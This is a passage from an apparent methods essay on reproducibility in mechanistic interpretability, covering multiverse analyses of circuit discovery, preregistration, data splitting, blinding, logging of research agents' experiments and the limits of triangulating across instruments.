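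They also changed the search settings. For the task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, summing edge effects over prompts gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.57 to the median circuit. Taking the median effect instead gave 0.09, although both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 20% of prompts. Circuits for the Mary task varied similarly between settings, but their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts, so they are weak evidence about circuits that match the model well.

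Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if resampling gives an average Jaccard index above 0.8. They caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since better estimates or more data might reduce the instability.

### Changing all the settings together

The preprint *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a preregistered multiverse analysis, which repeated circuit searches under different settings. Because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, Mahale asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same statement.

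The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary task. It combined seven discovery objectives, 22 pairings of an ablation with a type of corrupted prompt, two prompt variants, five random samples of prompts, four metrics and three thresholds. Each option came from a published implementation. The combinations gave 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

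A fixed program assigned each circuit one of nine possible claims, based on which third of the model's layers dominated it (early, middle or late) and whether its size was sparse, moderate or distributed. One such claim is "sparse, mainly in late layers".

Mahale summarises agreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, produce different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications produce claim $c$, it is

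$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The modal share $\pi^*$ is the fraction that produce the commonest claim. Suppose ten specifications give these claims:

| Claim | Specifications | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 4 | 6 |
| Late layers, sparse | 3 | 3 |
| Late layers, moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Middle layers, sparse | 1 | 0 |

Ten specifications form 45 pairs, of which 10 agree and 35 disagree, so the flip rate is 35/45, or about 78%. The modal share is 40%.

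Mahale calls a claim filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^*\ge1-\alpha$. At the study's loosest tolerance, 0.20, at least eight of the ten specifications must agree. Even then, if the other two shared a different claim, 16 of the 45 pairs of specifications, or 36%, would disagree.

In the real data, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%, so the claim failed at every tolerance. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", followed by "late layers, sparse" at 28.5%. The broadest version of the claim, written for someone affected by the system's decision, had only two possible values but still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

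Mahale then calculated how often claims would differ if all analysts agreed on one setting.

| Setting held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric helps most, but leaves most of the disagreement. The choice between the two prompt variants contributes very little by comparison.

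### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Circuit size followed from the threshold rather than being a separate setting, and ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Mahale warns that this variation in size distorted several of the pooled results. Removing size from the claim and comparing only circuits with the same number of edges reduces the flip rate to 27.1%.

The contrast between early and late layers partly reflects circuit size. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because the only other claim common enough was about sparse circuits. These very large circuits therefore make up about two-thirds of the specifications that support the "early layers, distributed" claim.

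The same qualification applies to the low overlap between circuits, where the median pair had a Jaccard index of 0.04. A large difference in size can make the index low even when one circuit contains the other. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their index is only 0.001. A low index therefore doesn't show that the searches found unrelated parts of the model.

Mahale also turned random sets of edges of the same sizes into claims. The table gives flip rates within each size for claims that still include the size class.

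| Edges | Circuits found | Flip rate | Flip rate for random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

When circuits of all sizes were pooled, random circuits had a lower flip rate than discovered ones (67.7% against 73.2%). Among circuits of equal size, random circuits had the higher rate (42.3% against 27.5%), and Mahale concludes that the searches pick up real information. The discovered circuits lose this advantage between 500 and 2,000 edges, because a large random set touches almost every component and so always leads to the same claim.

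The 27% figure also combines small and large circuits. About 40% of the same-size pairs are circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and none of those pairs disagree. Among pairs of circuits with up to 2,000 edges, about 45% disagree, which is the more relevant figure for a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to interpret.

In these results, random circuits of 1,000 edges or more have a modal share of 100%, so they would pass the filability criterion at any tolerance. Agreement among specifications is therefore only a minimum requirement. The modal share also depends on which specifications the analyst lists, as does the median of any multiverse analysis.

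### The discarded specifications and the missing replication

The threshold removed 52.3% of the specifications, but the share varied by metric. It removed 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops without the circuit, and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. The figures were 63.0% for Kullback–Leibler divergence and 67.9% for logit difference. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the claims, although the grid was designed to give it a quarter of the specifications.

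Mahale's formula weights every pair equally, and about 77% of the pairs that share a metric use comprehensiveness. The 59.4% result for a fixed metric therefore mostly describes how much claims vary under comprehensiveness. Analysts who all used logit difference might agree more or less often.

The study covers one task on one model, GPT-2 small, so for now its exact percentages apply only there. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size with a different architecture, using the same settings but three random samples of prompts instead of five. Mahale had not run it as of the August version and does not appear to have published a result by early October 2026. The broader finding that settings matter has more support, since Zhang and Nanda, Miller and colleagues, and Méloux and colleagues all found it using other designs and, between them, several models and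 tasks.

### Comparing circuits for two prompts

If a researcher finds the ABBA circuit with one set of settings and the BABA circuit with another, any difference between the circuits may come from the settings. The settings can easily differ when the researcher compares a new circuit with a published one.

The threshold alone can have this effect, even with a single prompt. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) built one graph of feature-to-feature effects for each of 50 short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, then pruned each graph with nine combinations of thresholds. Two pruned versions of the same graph had an average Jaccard index of 0.33, compared with 0.35 for 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose thresholds to remove different parts of the graph, so smaller changes would probably matter less. Still, if an ABBA circuit and a BABA circuit were pruned in different ways, an index of 0.33 between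 them would not be evidence of different routes.

Parekh's remedy is to keep only the edges that survive all nine prunings. In a patching test, the components in these consensus circuits shifted the output 57% as far as all the components in any pruned version did, compared with 20% for the same number of randomly chosen components. For the Mary prompts, comparing how often each edge survives would be better, because an edge that survives all nine prunings for ABBA but only eight for BABA would be missing from the BABA consensus, though the two prompts hardly differ on it.

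Using the same threshold for both name orders can make the comparison unfair. If ablations have somewhat larger effects on BABA prompts, more BABA edges will pass it. A 100-edge circuit and a 200-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.5, even if one contains the other. Keeping the same number of edges for both orders avoids this size difference.

The corrupted prompts can also make two circuits look alike. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" in an ABBA prompt produces a BABA prompt with the answer "John". The equivalent replacement in a BABA prompt produces an ABBA prompt. Both searches then contrast the same two kinds of prompt in opposite directions. With resample ablation and logit difference, reversing the direction flips the signs of both the activation difference and the metric, and the two flips cancel. To the extent that the model responds linearly, and if every name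 appears in both roles, the searches will give each edge the same score regardless of which routes the model uses. The researcher can avoid this by corrupting both orders with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave the bag to".

Pooling the two orders in one search can also hide a difference between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing methods to datasets that mixed two tasks with distinct mechanisms. The methods returned a single circuit that combined both mechanisms and could still be faithful. The paper proposes grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging. In the Mary study, the researcher already knows which groups to compare and can search each one separately.

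Suppose the researcher does this with 200-edge circuits, two ablations and two metrics. For each combination, the researcher also finds circuits for the paraphrases, and gets these Jaccard indices:

| Ablation and metric | ABBA and BABA | Original and paraphrase | Excess difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample, logit difference | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Resample, Kullback–Leibler | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
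| Mean, logit difference | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Mean, Kullback–Leibler | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Suppose also that the ABBA circuit from the first row and the BABA circuit from the last have a Jaccard index of 0.14. Most of this apparent difference comes from the change of settings, because with the settings held fixed, name order reduces the overlap by at most 0.09 more than rewording does. Someone who saw only the 0.14 might wrongly conclude that the model uses almost entirely different routes for the two name orders.

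The excess is larger with resample ablation than with mean ablation under both metrics. The two ablations define different estimands, and averaging the four rows would hide this difference. To estimate how much each excess varies by chance, the researcher also needs to resample the prompt pairs and repeat every search. Four combinations of settings and four sets of prompts make 16 searches, so 100 resamples would take 1,600 searches. Mahale's study ran 1,320 searches on GPT-2 small, so this number is practical for a small model with a fast method such as EAP.

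## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Mahale preregistered the circuit study by writing a time-stamped analysis plan before seeing any results. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the test statistic is then $T(y;\phi)$ rather than $T(y;\phi(y))$, because the analysis choices $\phi$ no longer depend on the data $y$.

A researcher can still use earlier data to plan the analysis. If the researcher bases the analysis choices on a first set of prompts $y_0$ and then tests a second set $y$, the analysis is $T(y;\phi(y_0))$. Its error rate stays at 5% as long as the two sets are independent.

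With a preregistration, readers can compare the plan with the paper and see whether the researcher moved to another layer or kept adding prompts until the test passed. But a researcher can preregister a poor instrument. Someone who plans to compute CKA on 100 prompts in a 1,024-dimensional residual stream can follow the plan exactly and report a score that unrelated activations would also reach. Preregistration also doesn't stop a researcher from leaving a disappointing result unpublished.

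A registered report deals with both of these problems. Reviewers at a journal assess the question and the plan before the researcher has any results, so they can object to the instrument while there is still time to change it. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researcher follows the plan. The disadvantage is that the researcher has to wait for the review before running the analysis.

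Neither format catches programming errors or stops a researcher who has already run the analysis in private.

### A plan for the Mary prompts

The researcher has already seen many readings of the first 100 pairs, so those pairs count as exploration. The plan covers new ones.

| Item | What the researcher commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the final "to", swapping the names changes the residual stream more than rewording does |
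| Model | One set of weights, identified by checksum |
| Prompts | 100 templates drawn from a list of 1,000 unused ones, with 20 pairs each; no more prompts after seeing the result |
| Matching | Same most probable next token and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.02, for name swaps and rewordings alike |
| Exclusions | Names longer than one token; any template with fewer than 20 matched pairs among 60 candidates (draw another) |
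| Primary instrument | Cosine distance at layer 17 |
| Secondary instruments | CKA at layer 17; feature overlap at layer 12, as the median over five new dictionaries |
| Smallest difference that counts | An excess of 0.012 |

The researcher chose cosine distance and layer 17 after seeing that they gave a large excess, and testing new prompts doesn't change that. The plan therefore needs to justify the choice with a reason that doesn't depend on the result. For example, cosine distance registers a shared shift, which later heads could use. The plan should also disclose the earlier readings. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of the software around a language model, includes a record of what was known before the plan was frozen.

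The researcher already knows that dictionary A shows almost no excess and dictionary C a large one, so choosing either for the plan would practically decide the result. The researcher can avoid this by freezing the plan and then training five new dictionaries of A's size with new seeds. The plan also has to state how many active features the new dictionaries will have and the threshold for counting a feature as active.

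The researcher chose the limit of 0.012 by judgement. On the earlier pairs, switching to an unrelated pair increased the cosine distance by 0.120 more than rewording did, and the researcher treats a tenth of that as the smallest difference worth reporting. Control pairs would give a firmer basis for the limit.

Suppose that a template's average excess over its 20 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.04 across templates. With 100 templates, the standard error is 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.008 on either side of the estimate. The decision rule is:

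- If the whole interval lies above 0.012, report a difference. This takes an estimate above 0.020.
- If the whole interval lies below 0.012, report that any excess is negligible. This takes an estimate below 0.004.
- Otherwise, report the interval and call the question unresolved.

The study has an 84% chance of reporting a difference if the true excess is 0.024, the estimate from the first 100 pairs, and the same chance of reporting a negligible excess if the true excess is zero. But 0.024 was the largest of 24 readings, so it is probably an overestimate. If the true excess is 0.016, the chance of reporting a difference falls to 16%, and even 400 templates would raise it only to 50%. It is better to learn this before freezing the plan.

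Cosine similarity and CKA disagreed on the earlier pairs, so they may well disagree again. If only the cosine reading passes, the researcher will claim only a difference in cosine distance at layer 17, not a difference in how the prompts are arranged or which features are active. If only a secondary reading passes, the researcher will report that the main claim failed and treat the secondary reading as a lead for another study. Without these rules, the researcher could see the results and then dismiss an instrument as unreliable because its result was unwelcome.

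### Writing the plan after a quiet look

In a drug trial, nobody can analyse the outcomes before the patients have taken the drug. The Mary researcher has the model and the prompts on one computer, so they could compute all 96 readings, write a plan around the best one, and then timestamp the plan. The timestamp would prove that the plan existed by that date, but not that it was written before anyone ran the analysis.

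Even honest researchers can struggle to document the order of events. Khaous and Wisniewski registered ten predictions for their vowel study. Four have a preregistration file. Another four appear only in the script that tested them, and a dated record of that script predates its run. The other two have no record that an outsider could check. The researchers put their journal of verdicts under version control only after they had computed the first six verdicts.

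There are several ways to make a quiet look harder or less useful.

**New prompts.** The researcher can promise to choose the templates and names using a random seed from a public lottery draw held after the plan's date, so nobody can know in advance which prompts the study will use. This makes it useless to search beforehand for prompts that give a large excess by chance. The researcher could still benefit from having run thousands of similar prompts, without reporting them, to learn which layers have a large true excess.

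Shi and colleagues held out the Pythia models and fixed their four main hypotheses about them before downloading any of the weights. The first was that calibration would lower the trend in best-layer CKA by at least 0.10. The actual drop was 0.034, and it would be surprising for them to have made this wrong prediction if they had seen the results beforehand.

Testing a second model also changes the question, because the Mary result may still be true of the first model even if it fails to appear in the second. The plan needs a rule for matching layers between the models, since layer 17 of 24 corresponds to a point halfway between layers 8 and 9 of a 12-layer model.

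A colleague can blind the labels by tossing a coin for each template and, on heads, swapping the labels of the BABA prompt and the reworded ABBA prompt in all of that template's pairs, as in the layer test. The researcher receives only the activations with these labels. Each swap reverses the sign of the excess, so the expected value of the excess is zero. The researcher can therefore debug the code and settle the exclusions without seeing the effect of name order. The colleague then reveals the coin tosses, and the researcher runs the finished code once.

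This works only if the researcher has no other access to the activations. A strong effect can also reveal the labels, because differences due to name order may form a cluster visibly separate from those due to wording.

The software can automatically log the time, code version, model weights, prompts, settings and result of every run on a server where the researcher can't edit the record. Readers can then see how many specifications the researcher tried before freezing the plan. The log won't include runs on another computer, so it is better for finding analyses the researcher forgot to report than ones they hid deliberately.

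The log has to identify the inputs as well as the settings. Khaous and Wisniewski downloaded eleven models. For six of them, they found two revisions on the machine that had processed the models and no record of which revision they had used.

For the Mary study, using new prompts and keeping a log take little effort, and together they guard against most honest mistakes. Blinding requires a willing colleague. The best protection against someone deliberately looking at the results in secret is to test the claim on a model that nobody has yet been able to run, if the claim is broad enough to apply to it.

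### Exploring on one half and confirming on the other

A researcher with a fixed set of prompts can divide it in two. They:

1. set aside one half at random before computing any readings;
2. explore the other half freely, trying any layers, measures and dictionaries;
3. write the plan;
4. run the planned analysis once on the half they set aside.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, follows this procedure. For each model, the researchers committed a document that fixed the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical threshold for each prediction. They then tested each prediction once on the held-out data and reported all the results, including missed thresholds.

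The second half of the data can serve as a test only once. If the analysis fails and the researcher changes the layer and tries again, the second half has become part of the exploration. With three independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14%.

The two halves must also be independent, and a random division of the pairs doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the researcher has 2,000 pairs from ten templates and randomly puts 1,000 in each half. At every layer, the excess averages zero over all possible templates but varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average over these ten templates therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.0095 at each layer.

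Both halves contain the same ten templates, so they share these averages. If the researcher picks the best of 24 independent layers on the first half, that layer's excess in the second half will average about 0.018. If the standard deviation within templates is 0.10, treating the 1,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.003, so the false result will appear confirmed at more than five standard errors. If each half instead contains five of the ten templates, with none shared, the expected excess in the second half is zero.

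Dividing by template isn't enough if some templates are near-duplicates. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "When Mary and John drove to the shop, John gave the bag to" may be listed as separate templates, but they share most of their words, so both should be in the same half.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* checks for this by flagging each test item that shares a five-word sequence with an item from the search set, ignoring sequences that are too common or too rare. It then compares the results for flagged and unflagged items. For the Mary prompts, the researcher should first replace every name with a placeholder. Otherwise "Mary and John went to" and "Kelly and Tom went to" won't match, even though they have the same template.

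Code can also cause leaks. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined delphi, a program that writes explanations of dictionary features and tests them on passages meant to be new. Delphi reset the random seed before drawing each set of passages, so the explaining model had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

### What happened to preregistered predictions

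Researchers have only recently begun to preregister studies of model internals, and the available evidence comes from their own accounts, which show how often predictions fail and where plans go wrong. This evidence can't establish whether preregistration reduces false findings, because nobody has compared these studies with similar ones that had no plan.

Of the ten predictions in the vowel study, five failed, four were only partly right and one went untested. In two cases, Khaous and Wisniewski were right about a property of the data but wrong about its consequences. For example, they expected the spectral features to have more extreme values, so that summarising vowels by medians instead of means would narrow the trained models' lead over those features. The features did have more extreme values, but the lead widened.

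The plan also prevented at least one false finding. An early analysis gave a correlation near −0.9 between the number of vowel categories in a draw and a measure of spread. Three days earlier, the plan had specified that the test must hold the number of categories fixed. With that restriction, the correlation disappeared, because the number of categories had produced it automatically.

The plan didn't catch errors in the code. In one language, a mistake in averaging the recordings made an effect appear four times its true size. The result was plausible and in the expected direction, and for six weeks it was the main motivation for a draft of the paper. A set of automatic tests also passed only because it contained no tests.

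Shi and colleagues list the outcome of every prediction they preregistered. Here are some of them:

| Prediction or rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Calibration lowers the best-layer CKA trend by at least 0.10 in LLaMA-1 | Held |
| The same in Pythia | Failed; three tests that depended on it were not run |
| In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum keeps the trend's sign | Failed; the trend reversed |
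| A formula predicts neighbour overlap better than two simple baselines | Not run, because every way of estimating its inputs failed a preliminary check |
| A theorem about training objectives holds in a small model that meets its assumptions | All nine tests confirmed it |
| The same relationship appears in trained image networks | Failed |
| A test of activation width returns either "width artifact" or "genuine global loss" | Returned "genuine global loss", although the trend had not been lost |

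The last row shows how a plan can produce a false statement even when researchers follow it. The rule was to report "genuine global loss" if equalising the widths barely changed the CKA trend. The trend barely changed, but Shi and colleagues found no loss to explain at the fixed layers they tested, and they report that the label was false as worded. A safer label would describe only the observation ("equalising the widths doesn't change the trend") and leave the explanation for later.

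They also disclose more than ten deviations from their plans. In one experiment, they looked at a few results before fixing the tolerances. In another, they checked that two versions of the code agreed. The check failed because of differences below one ten-trillionth, and they accepted the failure after seeing which conclusion the decision rule gave. This looks harmless, but a numerical tolerance in the plan would have made that judgment unnecessary.

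Chen studied the automatic scoring of feature explanations. In one common data set, the token that most activates a feature is usually in the middle of the passage, so a scorer can do well by checking the middle token and ignoring the explanation. Chen tested whether this shortcut changes which features rank highest. Under the preregistered rule, the shortcut would count as harmful if scores from a model called Jev correlated more strongly with the shortcut's scores than with Jev's own scores on passages without the shortcut. The correlations were 0.51 with the shortcut's scores and 0.73 with Jev's own, so Chen concluded that harm had not been shown.

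Chen then applied the rule to artificial rankings that mixed the shortcut's ranking with the true one. The rule detected harm reliably only when the shortcut had a weight of about 0.6 or more, so the original test could have missed a milder effect. Before freezing the plan for the Mary study, the researcher could add a known excess to artificial activations and check that the decision rule detects it.

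Another of Chen's tests compared how well Jev and GPT-4 predict when neurons are active. After a pilot on 40 neurons, Chen fixed the main test and the wording of each possible conclusion, then ran the test on all 400. Jev did better on 256 of them, and on 232 of the 360 that weren't in the pilot. The second result is cleaner because the pilot couldn't have influenced it. In a preregistered follow-up with a coarser scoring scale, GPT-4 did better on rank correlation. Because the plan included that outcome, Chen had to report it alongside the one that favoured Jev.

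### Does a plan stifle exploration?

Much interpretability research consists of looking at activations to find out what is there. Before *Interpretability in the Wild*, nobody could have preregistered which heads copy names in GPT-2 small. A researcher who has to follow a plan might ignore an unexpected pattern or keep using an instrument after finding a better one.

Only confirmatory claims need a plan. A researcher can look at every layer, notice a pattern at layer 17 and publish it as an observation. To claim that the pattern has passed a test, they need new data and an analysis fixed in advance. Leavitt and Morcos similarly consider intuition essential, and suggest using interpretability methods to form hypotheses that other methods can then test.

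Shi and colleagues worked this way when they explained why calibration removes the CKA trend. They derived the explanation after seeing the BLOOMZ result, so they couldn't use that result to test it. They then used the explanation to predict results for three other model families. A rule against unplanned analysis would have prevented the discovery, but without the later predictions, readers would have had only an explanation fitted to a known result.

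Researchers can make the distinction clear by labelling each analysis. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which tests how models represent intermediate values, uses four labels:

- "pre-registered", if the researchers froze the thresholds and labels before the run;
- "rule before running", for a later analysis whose interpretation they wrote down before seeing its result;
- "exploratory", if they fixed the decision rule in code before the data but had no frozen plan;
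- "pilot", for a run that helped them design the plan and had no decision rule.

Labels are more informative than a single statement that a study was preregistered, because most studies contain several kinds of analysis.

Researchers can follow a plan without relying on a bad analysis. Late in the vowel study, Khaous and Wisniewski noticed that a group they called self-supervised included two models trained with supervision. Redefining the group would have been defensible, but they had preregistered its members and already seen the results, so they kept it and reported how much the choice mattered. The Mary researcher can likewise report the planned analysis first and a better one beside it.

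The objection is stronger when it comes to time. Writing a plan, generating new prompts and recruiting a colleague may take longer than the original analysis. A few days are worth spending on a claim that others will build on, but not on a minor observation, which the researcher can call exploratory.

### Research agents

Language models can now run interpretability experiments themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain what each component does. In each round, the agent read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose more experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls and averaged 4.5 rounds per component. Its final answer for each component was a short description and a summary of the key evidence, so someone who read only that answer wouldn't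 know how many other hypotheses the agent had considered.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that must write down a prediction, and which results would support or refute it, before running any code for a test. This resembles a small preregistration, but if the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another and tries again. If every hypothesis is wrong and each has a 10% chance of passing its test, the probability that at least one passes within five rounds is 41%. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and that failures more often came from incomplete test plans, code errors or hypotheses left unresolved.

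An agent can also try far more specifications than a person would. If it tries 1,000 independent ones and there is no real difference, the largest estimated difference will average about 3.2 standard errors above zero. Testing on new prompts would expose a lucky result, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had chosen among 1,000 estimands, so readers also need to know which specifications the agent tried.

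Agents are easier to monitor than people because they run experiments through software that can log every call. The researcher can keep the confirmation prompts on a server that the agent can't read. The agent submits a finished plan, and the server runs it once and returns the result. The researcher has to limit the total number of submissions across all copies of the agent, since 20 copies with one attempt each make 20 attempts.

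It is harder to control what an agent learned in training. Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent had memorised the published findings for at least one task. Khan and colleagues left the indirect object identification task out of their benchmark because an agent might recall the published circuit instead of working it out. An agent that plans the Mary study may therefore choose its layers from memory, even if it has never seen the researcher's data. This is legitimate prior knowledge when the model is new, as it would be for a person, but with GPT-2 small the agent may already know the answer that the plan is supposed to test.

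## What follows when instruments agree

Suppose the researcher runs the planned analysis of the Mary prompts, and cosine distance, CKA and feature overlap all show more change after a name swap than after a rewording. The researcher might then conclude that three instruments can't all be wrong. Scientists often reason this way and call it triangulation. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives the example of the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued that atoms exist partly because thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a mole of a substance) agreed.

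Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent procedures lead to it. If each of $m$ independent procedures is wrong with probability $p_0$, all of them are wrong with probability $p_0^m$. For three instruments that are each wrong 20% of the time, that is 0.8%. Wimsatt warns that researchers often assume independence on weak evidence, and that the robustness is then an illusion.

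### Four premises

An argument from agreement to "the model uses different routes" needs four premises:

1. The instruments address the same claim.
2. Each instrument can detect a difference in route, and usually reports nothing when there is none.
3. Their errors are independent.
4. The researcher didn't choose any of them because it agreed.

Under the first premise, two instruments can measure different quantities as long as the claim predicts both results, whereas a multiverse analysis requires a single estimand. But "same route" is vague enough to cover several claims. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five senses in which two models might have the same circuit, including what it does, where it is and how its parts connect. Instruments that agree on one of these claims can still disagree on another. Trott measured attention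 to the previous token in two ways, and the results agreed on when previous-token heads form during training but not on where they are in the model.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observations, which show what an activation correlates with, from interventions, which show what happens when a researcher changes it. Cosine distance, CKA and feature overlap are all observations, so even when they agree, they can't show that the model uses the difference they measure to produce "Mary".

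The second premise rules out instruments that report a difference for any pair of prompts. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers trained small models to have particular quirks and tested whether interpretability methods could find them. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, sparse autoencoder readings were so noisy that little valid signal remained, so the researchers left them out of the main results. The fourth premise allows researchers to drop an instrument for this kind of noise, but not for disagreeing with the others.

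### How much agreement is worth

A reading's likelihood ratio is the probability of that reading if the routes differ divided by its probability if they don't. Multiplying the prior odds of a difference by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose an instrument reports a difference in 80% of cases where there is one (its hit rate) and 20% of cases where there is none (its false-alarm rate). The ratio is $0.8/0.2$, or 4, when it reports a difference and $0.2/0.8$, or 1/4, when it reports none.

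Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that these ratios multiply if the readings are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. With even odds at the start and three such instruments reporting a difference, the odds become

$$1\times4\times4\times4=64,$$

or about 98%. If one shared source of error makes all three behave like a single instrument, the second and third readings add nothing. The odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

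Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose there is some chance that the three instruments behave as one, and that otherwise they are independent.

| Chance that they behave as one | Odds after three agree | Probability of different routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| 5% | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A 10% chance of a shared error cuts the odds by more than two-thirds, and adding more instruments doesn't restore them. A fourth agreeing instrument raises the odds only to 21 to 1, and with ten they fall to about 9 to 1. They fall because ten independent instruments with an 80% hit rate would all detect a real difference only 11% of the time, so complete agreement starts to suggest that the instruments aren't independent.

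Choosing which instruments to publish because they agree can mislead readers even more. Suppose a researcher runs ten independent instruments and publishes three that report a difference, provided at least three do. At least three will report a difference 32% of the time when the routes are the same, and almost always when they differ. A reader who knew about this rule would put the odds that the routes differ at about 3 to 1, not 64 to 1. If exactly three of the ten had reported a difference, all ten results together would have given odds of $4^3/4^7$, or 256 to 1 in favour of the same route.

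### Where shared errors come from

Stegenga and Menon describe a case in which agreement misled biologists for years. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers saw what looked like a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, using both electron and light microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. Most scientists now think mesosomes are artifacts. The observations had relied on the same technique for preparing the samples.

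A conclusion can be true even when the results supporting it share a source of error. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six used the same purified sample, which could have contained undetected protein. The conclusion turned out to be right, but the six results together supported it less than they seemed to.

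In the Mary study, every similarity measure starts from the same recorded activations, much as Avery's tests started from the same sample. The table lists this and four other possible sources of shared error. Its last column covers an activation patching experiment, in which the researcher replaces the attention output at "to" in an ABBA prompt, first with the output from its BABA partner and then with the output from its paraphrase. The researcher reports a difference if the BABA replacement changes the score for "Mary" more than the paraphrase replacement does.

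| Source | How it makes similarity measures agree | Does patching share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | The rewording adds a token and the name swap doesn't, so every baseline may be too high | Yes, if it uses the same rewordings |
| Token frequency | The rewording replaces a common word with a rare one, which may also raise every baseline | Yes, if it uses the same rewordings |
| Position | The activations record where "Mary" stood, even if no later layer uses this | Mostly not |
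| Imperfect output matching | "Mary" is slightly less probable after BABA prompts, so activations near the output differ | Partly, because the replacement can carry over the lower confidence |
| Same activations | An unusual sample of prompts, or a recording from the wrong token, affects every measure | Partly, because it uses the same prompts but runs the model again |

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) lists two practical problems among its limitations. Sentences in different languages have different numbers of tokens. A model may also be more confident in one language, so causal tracing (a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise) may need more noise in that language.

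A few dominant directions in the activations can also affect several measures at once. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied how far each of 21 language models shares representations across languages. In Qwen3-8B, random pairs of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and at one layer two directions held 98% of the variance. At that layer, any measure that gives more weight to directions with more variance will mainly reflect those two, so two such measures can agree for that reason alone.

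Instruments can also miss the same difference. If the name swap adds the same vector to every activation, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance will all fail to detect it. Their three readings of "no difference" will then look like odds of 64 to 1 for the same route.

Even researchers who disagree can share an error. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a group. Biologists on both sides of the debate had built them, and almost all of the models predicted that group selection rarely matters. When the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, he found strong effects. He then identified five unrealistic assumptions common among the models, each of which made group selection look weaker, and every model contained at least three of them.

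### Can researchers establish independence?

Stegenga and Menon think that researchers usually can't tell whether their evidence is independent in the sense the multiplication requires. Instruments can lack this independence even when they rely on entirely different theories and materials. In their example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%, even though the hair and blood tests have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon concede that the example is contrived and don't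 claim that such cases are frequent.

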